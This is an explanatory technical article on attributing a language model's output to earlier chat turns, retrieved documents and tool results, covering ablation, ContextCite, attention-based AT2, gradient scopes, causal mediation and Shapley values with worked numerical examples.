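# Attributing a language model's output across turns, retrieved documents and tool results

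## What does it mean to attribute an answer to earlier turns and tool results?

Attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input, or which steps of its internal computation, led it to produce a particular piece of text. People use it to check a claim, find the document that caused an error, or work out whether an agent acted on a user's request or on a stray sentence in a web page. Researchers built most attribution methods for one prompt and one answer, but models now do much of their work in longer exchanges, where they search, run programs, read the results and write several intermediate messages before the final answer. By then, much of the model's input is text it wrote itself.

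### From tokens to transcripts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. If X is the input and the output Y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$p(Y \mid X) = p(y_1 \mid X) \cdot p(y_2 \mid X, y_1) \cdot p(y_3 \mid X, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

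Attention is the mechanism through which earlier tokens affect the next one. At each layer, a set of attention heads assigns weights to the earlier positions and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. Anyone who has the model can read the weights, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) cites earlier work that often found them unreliable as explanations of the model's behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of causal structure inside language models, notes that masking prevents activity at a later position from causing activity at an earlier one.

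A language model receives a chat as a single long sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages in order and adds markers that show the role of each: system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. The full recorded sequence is the transcript, and each message in it is a turn. To use an external tool, the model writes a tool call, which consists of a function's name and arguments, inside an assistant turn. A program runs the function and appends the output as a tool result, and the model continues from there. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) uses simulated airline and retail conversations for testing, with transcripts that average 27 turns and about 7,000 tokens.

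Many models write reasoning text before they act, and the software around an agent may keep that text in the sequence for later turns or drop it. The choice changes what the model does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when its history omitted the earlier reasoning, and about 3,600 when the history retained it. Because text that shaped one turn may be gone by the next, anyone who wants to explain a turn needs the sequence as it stood when the model wrote that turn.

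In a plain prompt, somebody supplied every source, so an explanation can stop once it identifies the source, but a transcript mixes text of different origins. Tang and colleagues call system and user turns exogenous, because their content comes from outside the model, and assistant turns endogenous, because the model generated them. An assistant turn can therefore cause a later answer while having causes of its own. Tool results fit neither label well, because their content comes from outside but the model wrote the arguments that requested it. If an agent miscopies a customer number, the database will return an accurate record of the wrong customer, and crediting the answer to that record leaves out the copying error.

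*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move from explaining one prediction to explaining a trajectory of states, actions and observations. In its experiments, SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many agent runs, but did not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. This result applies only loosely to transcripts, because the methods scored ratings of behaviour, such as tool correctness, rather than turns or sentences. It does show how easily someone debugging an agent can use a method that answers a well-posed question other than the one they have in mind.

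### Which words, which passages, which internal steps

Attribution methods can be grouped by what they are used to find. Input attribution is used to find which tokens influenced the output. Context attribution does the same for larger pieces of the input, such as sentences, retrieved documents or whole turns. Circuit tracing is used to find the internal features (recurring patterns of activity inside the network) through which the input produced the output.

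Input attribution and context attribution differ mainly in how finely they divide the input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry define a token attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, an output and a list of sources, and returns one number for each source. A source can be any part of the input, from a token to a paragraph, and their definition allows the input to be a series of messages between a user and the model. The output can be a full response or part of one, called the target span. Each number should reflect the source's influence, and they say a source influences the target span if removing the source would substantially change what the model generates. Removing or masking a source to measure this is called ablation.

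Circuit tracing, by contrast, describes a mechanism. In principle, it can distinguish a model that copied a date from one that calculated the same date, even if both relied on the same sentence. Chaduvula and colleagues note that methods of this type remain focused on a single inference step. This limits their use for agents, because the text of one turn may take hundreds of such steps and the answer may depend on a dozen turns.

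### Causing a statement and supporting it

"Attribution" can also mean linking a statement to sources that support it, as a footnote does. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this sense as Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement s is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary hearer would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to P, s".

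Conversation complicates the test because a reply's meaning can depend on earlier turns. In Rashkin and colleagues' main example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and the system names "Wonderwall Music". The user then asks how old he was when it was released, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". That reply can't be tested alone because it doesn't specify who "he" is or when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues first replace it with what they call its explicature, a paraphrase that has the same meaning but can be understood without the conversation. Here, the paraphrase is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the paraphrase, since his age can be calculated from the two dates. If a reply's meaning is unclear even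 with the earlier turns, it fails the test before it is checked against a source.

This scheme uses earlier turns to determine what the reply means, but it attributes the answer only to the document. If someone deleted the question about Harrison's album, the model would very probably write something else. The question is therefore a source of the answer in the causal sense, even though it contains no information about anyone's age.

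*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) names the two senses in its title. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to produce it. The paper used "contributive" only for the influence of training data, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the term to text in the model's context in *ContextCite*. The same passages would support a sentence whichever model wrote it, but the causes of the sentence depend on the particular model and input.

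Support and causal influence can each occur without the other. Suppose a model misreads a fact in an article and states something false. A search for support would find nothing in the article, but a causal method should identify the misread fact, which someone correcting the error needs to know. If the model instead learned a fact in training and would have stated it with or without the article, the article supports the statement but had no part in producing it. A citation to the article would look correct but would be misleading about how the model produced the statement.

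### An airline refund, traced back

Tang and colleagues open with a customer-service conversation that illustrates this. In turn 28, an airline's agent tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on earlier turns as follows.

| Turn | Written by | Content | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | user | the customer's user ID | nothing earlier |
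| between 3 and 9 | assistant | lookup calls that start from the ID | turn 3 |
| 9 | tool | a record with an insurance field | the call that requested it |
| 23 | user | a health reason for cancelling | nothing earlier |
| 24 | assistant | a judgement that the customer is eligible | turns 9 and 23 |
| 28 | assistant | the claim of a full refund | turn 24 |

These dependencies form a provenance graph, with an arrow from each turn to each turn it depends on. A source's provenance depth is the number of arrows between it and the target span, which is different from the number of turns between them. The health reason is five turns back but only two arrows away. The user ID is 25 turns back and at least four arrows away.

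The ID also shows why a test of support cannot replace a test of cause. "According to turn 3, the insurance will provide a full refund" is absurd, since turn 3 contains only an identifier. But without that identifier there would have been no lookup, no insurance field and no basis for the judgement in turn 24. Turns 9 and 23 do better on the "according to" test, because together they establish that the customer had insurance and was cancelling for health reasons. They still don't fully support the claim, which also needs a coverage rule connecting illness with a full refund. An airline's agent would normally get such rules in its system message. The recorded conversations in Tang and colleagues' benchmark omit the airline's policy, so the annotation instructions say to give no source to claims that only restate it. The graph therefore lacks the premise that a customer disputing the refund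 would want to see.

The benchmark's definition counts an earlier turn as a dependency only if the later one would be wrong or incomplete without its content. A turn that supplies a value counts, as does one that chooses between options ("the other card"), but a turn that only expresses a general aim does not. Language models drew the dependency graphs, and people checked samples of them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs are a carefully built annotation standard, and that agreement with them is not agreement with the model's internal causal graph. The table therefore shows what information the claim needs, but not whether the model, when it wrote turn 28, relied on the judgement in turn 24 or worked out eligibility again from turns 9 and 23.

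### Direct, indirect and total effects

Work on language models has borrowed its vocabulary for that question from causal inference, using definitions that Pearl (2013) gave in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. One of his examples is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill's chemistry may raise the risk, which is a direct effect. The pill also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis. This is an indirect effect, with pregnancy as the mediator. The total effect is the change in risk when people take the pill and everything else is free to respond. Because the direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions here, the total effect could be small even if both are large.

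In the airline conversation, take the health reason in turn 23 as the cause and the refund claim in turn 28 as the outcome. The mediators are turns 24 to 27. Write u for turn 23 as recorded and u′ for a changed version in which the customer has simply changed their plans. Write m for turns 24 to 27 as recorded and m′ for the same turns as they would have come out after u′. Let y(u, m) be the probability that the model makes the refund claim after reading u and m. Then, measuring each effect as a fall in that probability:

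- Direct effect: y(u, m) − y(u′, m). The customer's reason changes, but the recorded judgement that they are eligible stays in place.
- Indirect effect: y(u, m) − y(u, m′). The health reason stays, but the later turns are the ones that would have followed a change of plans.
- Total effect: y(u, m) − y(u′, m′). The reason changes and everything after it changes accordingly.

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems but need not in others. For example, suppose the claim has probability 0.90 in the recorded conversation, 0.85 if only the reason changes, 0.40 if only the later turns change, and 0.05 if both change. The direct effect is 0.05 and the indirect effect is 0.50, but the total effect is 0.85, which is 0.30 more than their sum. The gap arises because the health reason and the eligibility judgement are partly redundant, so when one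 is removed, the other still partly supports the claim. This redundancy is common in transcripts because assistants restate what users and tools have just told them.

These definitions correspond to two experiments. Fixed-transcript scoring changes a source, keeps all later text as it was and measures the probability of the recorded output, which gives a direct effect. A rerun changes the source and lets the model, and where possible its tools, run again from that point, which gives a total effect. Once the customer's record is in the transcript, the user ID in turn 3 should have a direct effect close to zero on the refund claim. Its total effect could be very large, since a missing or wrong ID would have prevented the lookup from finding that record.

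Pearl points out that nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but we can rerun a language model from the same transcript as often as we like. Rerunning the rest of the conversation is harder. If the customer had given a different reason, the agent might have refused to cancel, the customer might have argued, and there might be no turn 28 to compare. A full rerun needs stand-ins for the customer and the airline's database, and its result depends partly on how good they are.

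Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much a hint affects a model's answer directly and how much it acts through the reasoning the model writes. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is…") and looked at cases where the written reasoning never mentioned it. To measure the direct effect, they showed the model the hinted question with the reasoning it had written without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they showed it the original question with the reasoning it had written under the hint. With this hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three of the smaller models they tested, on all three datasets. Which effect was larger varied. For Gemma-3-4B the direct effect was clearly larger on two of the datasets, while for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger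 on two. A source can evidently act through an intermediate text that contains no visible trace of it, so matching words is an unreliable way to recover causes.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action, then forced the model to choose. Over 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when only the first tenth of the reasoning was transplanted. Such blunt mismatches would rarely occur in normal use, so the figures don't measure the usual balance of influence between prompt and reasoning, but they show that a model can follow what appears to be its own earlier reasoning over the situation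 described in the prompt.

A mediator can be text or a component inside the model. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied the same definitions to single neurons and attention heads, measuring how much of the effect of changing a word in the prompt passed through each one. Circuit tracing adopts this approach, treating intermediate steps inside the network as mediators. The airline conversation has both kinds of mediator. The health reason affected the model's internal activity, which produced the words of turn 24, and those words then passed through the same network again and influenced turn 28.

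## How do methods score the parts of a context in a single pass?

A single-pass method takes the transcript as recorded, picks one target span and scores every earlier source. This is fixed-transcript scoring, so each score estimates a source's direct effect on the span. "Single pass" means one sweep across the earlier text, which can take anywhere from almost no computation to hundreds of model runs.

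The usual unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of the network over a sequence of tokens. Scoring an existing answer takes less compute than writing one, because a single forward pass over the whole transcript gives the probability of every recorded token.

| Way of scoring | Passes per target span | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the wording of source and target | none | the text |
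| Remove each source in turn | one per source, plus one | probabilities of a given text |
| Remove random halves of the context and fit weights | 32 to 256 | probabilities of a given text |
| Read the attention weights | one | the model's internals |
| Compute gradients | one forward, at least one backward | the model's internals |

Comparing wording is the only option for someone who has nothing but the text. A small embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the similarity between the source's vector and the target's. Tang and colleagues measured about 0.05 seconds per target for this method. Because it detects only resemblance, it can miss a source that matters but doesn't resemble the target, such as a customer's "yes" that authorises a purchase.

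### Leaving out one source at a time

The most direct scorer, leave-one-out, ablates each source in turn. If X is the transcript before the target span Y, and sᵢ is one source in it, then

$$\text{score}_i = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s_i)$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the answer became half as probable without the source. A negative score means the answer became more probable, as might happen with a sentence that pointed to a different answer.

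The method needs an interface that reports the probability of text the caller supplies, which a chat service that only returns new text doesn't offer. Doubling the length of the transcript also roughly quadruples the computation, because there are more sentences to remove and more text to process in each pass.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces this computation in several ways, including caching. Each token's internal state depends only on earlier tokens, so when a sentence is removed, software can reuse the stored states for everything before it and recompute only what follows. Averaged over all sources, this halves the arithmetic. In the paper's tests, it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast and left the scores the same apart from rounding error. The saving would be very uneven in a transcript, because removing a sentence from the latest tool result requires almost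 no recomputation, while removing one from the system message at the top means recomputing nearly everything.

Another shortcut is to search by group, first scoring each paragraph by removing it whole. The method keeps the few paragraphs with the highest scores, then removes single sentences from a context containing only those paragraphs. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. In a transcript, turns would be the obvious groups. With 77 sentences in 17 turns, a scorer could remove each turn, keep the best three and then test their 14 or so sentences, which takes 31 ablations instead of 77. But a shortened conversation may make less sense than a shortened set of encyclopaedia paragraphs, because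 it could contain a tool result without the call that requested it.

A smaller model can also score the sources, because it only has to estimate how probable the large model's answer is with and without each one. On the same questions, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out.

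These results are impressive, but they come from question answering over documents that averaged between about 1,200 and 4,100 tokens. Liu and colleagues truncated or excluded the longest documents because they needed exact scores for comparison. It is unclear whether a small model would rank the sentences of a 12,000-token conversation full of database records the way a large one does.

Researchers can also use stand-ins to examine transcripts from models whose internals are closed. Tang and colleagues used open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters to score conversations written by GPT-4.1. The scores describe how the smaller model depends on the text, and applying them to GPT-4.1 assumes that it depended on the text in the same way.

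### Random ablations and a linear fit

ContextCite, the 2024 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gets some information about every source from each pass, whereas leave-one-out uses a separate pass to test each source.

1. Choose a random subset of the sources, keeping each with probability one half.
2. Remove the others and compute the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
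4. Repeat, then fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources present. Each source's weight in the formula is its score.

The conversion to log-odds in step 3 matters because a probability must be between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can be any number. Log-odds can also be any number. Suppose an answer has log-odds of −2 when the context includes none of three sources, and the sources add 3, 1 and 0 to the log-odds.

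| Sources present | Log-odds | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 2 | 0.88 |
| all but the first | −1 | 0.27 |
| all but the second | 1 | 0.73 |
| all but the third | 2 | 0.88 |
| only the third | −2 | 0.12 |

Leave-one-out, which uses log-probabilities, would score these sources 1.19, 0.19 and 0. This makes the first look more than six times as important as the second, although it contributes only three times as much to the log-odds. The scores also don't add up, because removing the first two sources together lowers the log-probability by 2.00, not by 1.37. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero and turns the rest into shares. Here the shares would be 86% and 14%, compared with 75% and 25% for the weights. Neither pair is wrong, but someone who reads "86% of the credit" should know that the figure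 depends on the scale. The choice of scale matters most for short spans to which the model assigns high probability, such as a date or an amount. A long span has a tiny probability, so changes in its log-probability and log-odds are nearly the same.

For the fit, ContextCite uses a method called LASSO, which prefers solutions in which most weights are exactly zero. If vⱼ is the list of ones and zeros that records which sources ablation j kept, and yⱼ is the resulting log-odds, LASSO finds the intercept b and weights w that minimise

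$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - b - w \cdot v_j\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The last term penalizes every non-zero weight. With λ at 0.01, the value Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, fitting all eight subsets of the example would give weights of 2.96, 0.96 and 0.

Four well-chosen ablations are enough to find four unknowns, such as three weights and an intercept. Transcripts are harder because they have many more parts to score. Tang and colleagues built their benchmark from two collections of simulated tool-using conversations: ConFETTI, with about 17 turns each, and TauBench, the longer airline and retail set. The median ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences, which gives 78 unknowns, but they ran 64 ablations. With fewer measurements than unknowns, the problem is underdetermined, so many sets of weights fit the measurements equally well, and the penalty on non-zero weights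 determines which set is chosen.

A method can need fewer ablations than there are sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a known result on sparse regression that the number of ablations needed grows like k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. In one of their examples, 32 ablations gave an accurate formula for a context of 98 sentences, because two sentences accounted for most of the effect. For 77 sentences, k log d is about 22 if five matter and about 65 if fifteen do, leaving aside a constant factor. So 64 ablations may be plenty for a claim that repeats one field of a database record, but too few for a turn that sums up a long exchange. The result also assumes that the sources' effects add up in log-odds, which may not be true when sources repeat each other.

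In a single pass on ConFETTI, ContextCite found about 41% of the original user and system turns behind a claim, while plain similarity of wording found about 59%. Tang and colleagues suspect that sparsity hurt ContextCite in their tests. Sparsity can't fully explain the result, though, because attention averaging, which gives every sentence at least a little weight, found only 35% with the same model.

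Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the fit by setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the formula predicts their results. The passes can run in parallel, and one set of ablations works for every sentence of the same response.

Even so, ContextCite was easily the slowest scorer that Tang and colleagues tried. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor, it took 9.5 seconds per target on ConFETTI and 25.5 seconds on TauBench. Both runs used 64 ablations, so the extra time on TauBench came only from longer passes. A longer conversation also has more sentences, so the fit has to estimate more unknowns from the same 64 measurements.

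Memory was a tighter limit than time. The software stored a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position of every ablated copy, so each batch was capped at 32,768 tokens. At 7,000 tokens per transcript, four copies fit in a batch, so 64 ablations take sixteen batches. This limit comes more from the implementation than the method, which only needs the probabilities at the target span.

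### Attention weights, averaged and learned

Attention weights are a by-product of running the model, so a scorer that uses them needs no ablations when it attributes an answer. The simplest version averages over all L layers, all H heads in each layer and all tokens of the target span, then adds up the tokens of each source:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{L H |Y|} \sum_{\ell, h} \sum_{i \in Y} \sum_{j \in s} A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

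Here A is the weight from target token i to source token j. Scoring this way took Tang and colleagues about 0.2 seconds per target on ConFETTI, while ContextCite took nearly fifty times as long.

Length affects these scores. The weights from any one token add up to 1 over everything it can see, so each new turn divides the same total among more tokens. Tang and colleagues report that sentence scores typically fall between 0.01 and 0.15 and can't be compared across parts of a conversation. Adding up token weights also favours long sources. A sentence splitter made for prose may treat an entire database record as one sentence, which then gets the combined weight of several hundred tokens.

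Storing the attention weights also takes a lot of memory. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the complete attention matrices of a 7,000-token transcript contain about 50 billion numbers, or 100 gigabytes at two bytes each. Tang and colleagues avoided this by saving the network's internal states and recomputing only the rows for the target span. For a 20-token span, those rows take up less than 0.3 gigabytes.

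The bigger objection is that heads do different jobs, and an average mixes them together. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a model answering a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 gave high weight to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25. Heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weight to apparently unrelated words, and the overall average was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word.

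Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where a is the attention that one head pays to source s, averaged over the target span. The coefficients θ come from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers removed random halves of the sources 32 times and recorded the log-odds of the answer each time. They then adjusted θ until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with those log-odds. A head gets a large coefficient if its attention tends to fall on text whose removal changes the answer.

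Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. ContextCite would need as many for 1,000 responses at 64 ablations each. After training, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass if the internal states are available. It matched a linear model fitted separately to each example with many ablations. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

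Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, scoring sentences from both the context and the model's own reasoning. AT2 again beat attention averaging and gradients. This experiment is their closest to a transcript because the model wrote some of the sources, though it is still a test of direct effects.

It is less clear how well AT2's learned coefficients carry over to long tool-using conversations. Tang and colleagues took the published coefficients for four models and compared the scorers' choices with their own annotated dependencies, using a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and spurious links. In a single pass, averaged over the four models, AT2 scored 40.2 on ConFETTI, attention averaging 38.4 and ContextCite 38.1. On TauBench they scored 18.1, 18.8 and 17.1 respectively. Neither AT2's learned coefficients nor ContextCite's 64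 ablations improved much on attention averaging. But the annotations don't measure causal influence, so a method could predict the effects of ablation well without scoring any higher on this measure.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called its embedding. A single backward pass, running from the output back through the layers, computes the gradient for every embedding, which makes it an attractive substitute for hundreds of ablations.

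Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, give a general form of the idea. Let y be the final internal state from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, let xₜ be the embedding of token t, and let v be a direction in the space of such states. The influence of token t is

$$\left\lVert v^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

A token's score is the largest shift along v, per unit of change, that a tiny change to the token could cause. The choice of v determines what the score explains. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the raw score of one chosen word, and Fisher Scope uses the direction that most changes the whole distribution over next words. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y, because the length of y controls how confident the prediction is.

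These methods were tested on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using short story passages and German-English translations. Each test removed the top-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is surprising because neither uses the correct word. It is also a reason for care when attributing claims in a transcript, because both methods explain what the model was inclined to write in general. If the recorded claim was an unlikely choice, they may explain the alternatives better than the claim.

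Gradients can underestimate the effect of removing a source, as the three-source example shows. Suppose each source has a dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and all the dials are at 1. The slope of the log-probability is (1 − p) times the weight, which gives 0.36 for the first source and 0.12 for the second. These slopes keep the 3-to-1 ratio of the weights, which leave-one-out distorts. But removing the first source lowers the log-probability by 1.19 and removing the second lowers it by 0.19, so the gradient captures less than a third of the first source's effect. The gradient measures the slope only where all the dials are at 1, and removing a source moves its dial all the way to 0.

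Reports conflict on how long a backward pass takes compared with a forward pass. Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for a backward pass and 0.069 for a forward pass on a short translation prompt. In the AT2 tests, which used longer prompts and a larger model, a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass. Liu and colleagues switched off the gradients for the model's parameters, which attribution doesn't need, and this may explain part of the difference. Each of their backward passes explains only one next-token prediction, so a span of 20 tokens takes 20 passes unless the user combines the predictions into one quantity, such as the span's log-probability.

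Memory is likely to be the harder limit on a long transcript. To work backwards, the software has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass for every token in every layer. If a model has 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the software keeps ten such vectors per token per layer (a rough guess), a 7,000-token transcript would need about 18 gigabytes on top of the model itself. That figure grows in proportion to the transcript's length. Software can discard the intermediate results and recompute them when needed, but that takes more time.

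### Deleting text or masking it

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and the training of AT2 all depend on removing a source, which can be done in more than one way. ContextCite deletes the text and joins what remains, which works with any interface that reports probabilities. But sentences depend on their neighbours. In an example from the ContextCite paper, the context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence is meant only to remove a fact about Charlie, but it also makes "He" refer to John, creating a false claim that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

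Deleting a source can do worse damage in a transcript. If the source is an assistant turn that contains a tool call, the next message is a tool result with no matching call. If it is a one-line reply, two user messages may end up side by side.

Masking leaves the text in place but blocks attention to it in every layer, so the model processes everything else without it. AT2 uses masking in training, and Tang and colleagues used it in the version of ContextCite they ran because it keeps the target span in the same position in every ablation. Masking requires control over the model's internals, and it doesn't solve the problem of John and Charlie, since "he" still has to refer to somebody.

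Deletion and masking both give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Training text is ordinarily intact, and the model can usually attend to every earlier token. Deletion leaves text that a person would be unlikely to write, and masking leaves gaps in the token positions, which may jump from 400 to 460. Leave-one-out removes one part at a time, while ContextCite removes about half of all sentences at once. Part of any fall in probability may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the missing information, and a single score can't separate the two.

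Liu and colleagues show that scores can depend heavily on what replaces the removed tokens. They first used zeros and then, as a check, each model family's padding token. Switching to the padding token lowered Fisher Scope's score for Gemma-3 4B on story passages from 1.81 to 0.52 and raised Temperature Scope's score for Qwen2.5 3B from 1.55 to 2.24. It also changed the top-scoring method for Gemma-3 4B on translation from Integrated Gradients, an older method, to Temperature Scope.

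## How is credit divided when sources repeat each other or the model already knew the answer?

Removing a source shows its influence only if the model can't get the same information elsewhere. Often it can, because another part of the context states the same fact or the model learned it in training.

Overlap between sources is normal in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection and puts the best passages into the model's context before the model answers. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) note in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that the search component typically scores each document individually, so several documents with the same fact can all rank highly. An agent adds more overlap when it repeats a search or looks up the same booking twice.

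Long documents also repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 154 questions about long PDFs and found that for 19.5% of them, a needed fact also appeared outside the place the benchmark's annotators had marked. In a larger pool that included these questions, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. People who reviewed a sample found that the model had missed some copies. Correcting for this would raise the overall share to about 30%, but the correction is based on only 15 questions.

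### One fact in two documents

Suppose documents A and B both state the year a bridge opened. The model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.9 with either document or both, and 0.1 with neither. Leave-one-out scores each document at 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.8.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids this. Start with an empty context, add the sources one at a time in a random order, and note how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. Document A gains 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4, and so is B's. In general, if D is the set of n sources and v(S) is the probability of the answer given only the sources in S, source j receives

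$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before j. With two documents, it is ½ when S is empty and ½ when S contains only the other document.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has together. The values add up to the whole effect of the context, sources that contribute equally get equal values, a source that never changes anything gets zero, and values for a sum of payoffs are the sums of the separate values. They also write that these properties generally fail for language models, because documents' contributions to an answer's log-likelihood aren't additive. That seems to confuse additivity across payoffs with additivity across documents.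 The Shapley value has all four properties whatever v is, but its scores don't reliably predict how the model would behave with only some of the documents. Here, adding A's score of 0.4 to the baseline of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.5 with A alone, but the true figure is 0.9.

A linear fit, the approach behind ContextCite, has the same problem. Fitted to the probabilities for all four subsets, it also gives each document a weight of 0.4, with an intercept of 0.3. It therefore predicts 0.3 for the empty context, where the actual probability is 0.1, and an impossible 1.1 for the context with both documents. Fitting log-odds instead removes the impossible value, but the prediction for the empty context is still 0.25.

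With more copies, the two rules give different results. If five documents state the year, each has a Shapley value of 0.16. In a fit to random halves of the context, a copy matters only when the other four are all absent, which happens in one subset out of sixteen, so each weight is 0.05. The five weights add up to 0.25, although the documents' joint effect is 0.8. So a fact that appears five times can look less important than one that appears once, even if the weights of all its copies are added up.

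Yuan and colleagues saw this division of credit when they ran ContextCite with 128 ablations. When the context also contained a copy of the fact, the marked passage scored about a third as much as a comparable passage whose fact appeared nowhere else. Its average rank was 13.0, compared with 2.7 for passages without copies. In this test, all the copies together received about as much credit as a single unrepeated passage.

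Real documents that share a fact are rarely perfect substitutes. Ross and colleagues asked models of 1 to 12 billion parameters questions about invented events and gave them up to five documents, each of which was enough for GPT-4o to find the answer. Adding exact copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve accuracy, but adding documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved it by 17% to 47%. So a weaker model can benefit from a second document that is redundant for a stronger one.

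### Two documents that work only together

Some questions take two steps to answer. Nematov and colleagues give the example of the weather in the capital of Suvsambil, an invented country, where one document names the capital and another describes that city's weather. In the pure form of this case, the answer has a probability of 0.1 unless both documents are present. The table compares this case with the bridge example and with a case in which each document adds the same amount.

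| | Either document is enough | Only the pair is enough | Each document adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither, one, both | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out, each | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weight in a linear fit, each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear prediction with neither | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

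When the answer needs both documents, leave-one-out gives each one full credit, so their scores add up to 1.6, twice the actual effect. The Shapley values always add up to the actual effect, but they are the same in all three columns. Someone who sees 0.4 and 0.4 can't tell whether deleting one document would do nothing or ruin the answer.

The last row contains the missing information. The interaction of A and B is

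$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction effect between two documents is negative when they can substitute for each other and positive when the model needs both. With more than two sources, this effect depends on what else is in the context, so *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a robotics paper, averages it over random sets of the other inputs.

The obstacle is the number of combinations. A conversation of 77 sentences has 2,926 pairs, and some answers depend on three or more sentences at once. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for those, which extends the approach from about 20 inputs to about 1,000. The interactions it found on HotpotQA matched human annotations, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) cuts this by a factor of ten, using the observation that interacting groups of inputs usually contain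 smaller groups that also matter, but it still needs far more runs than ContextCite.

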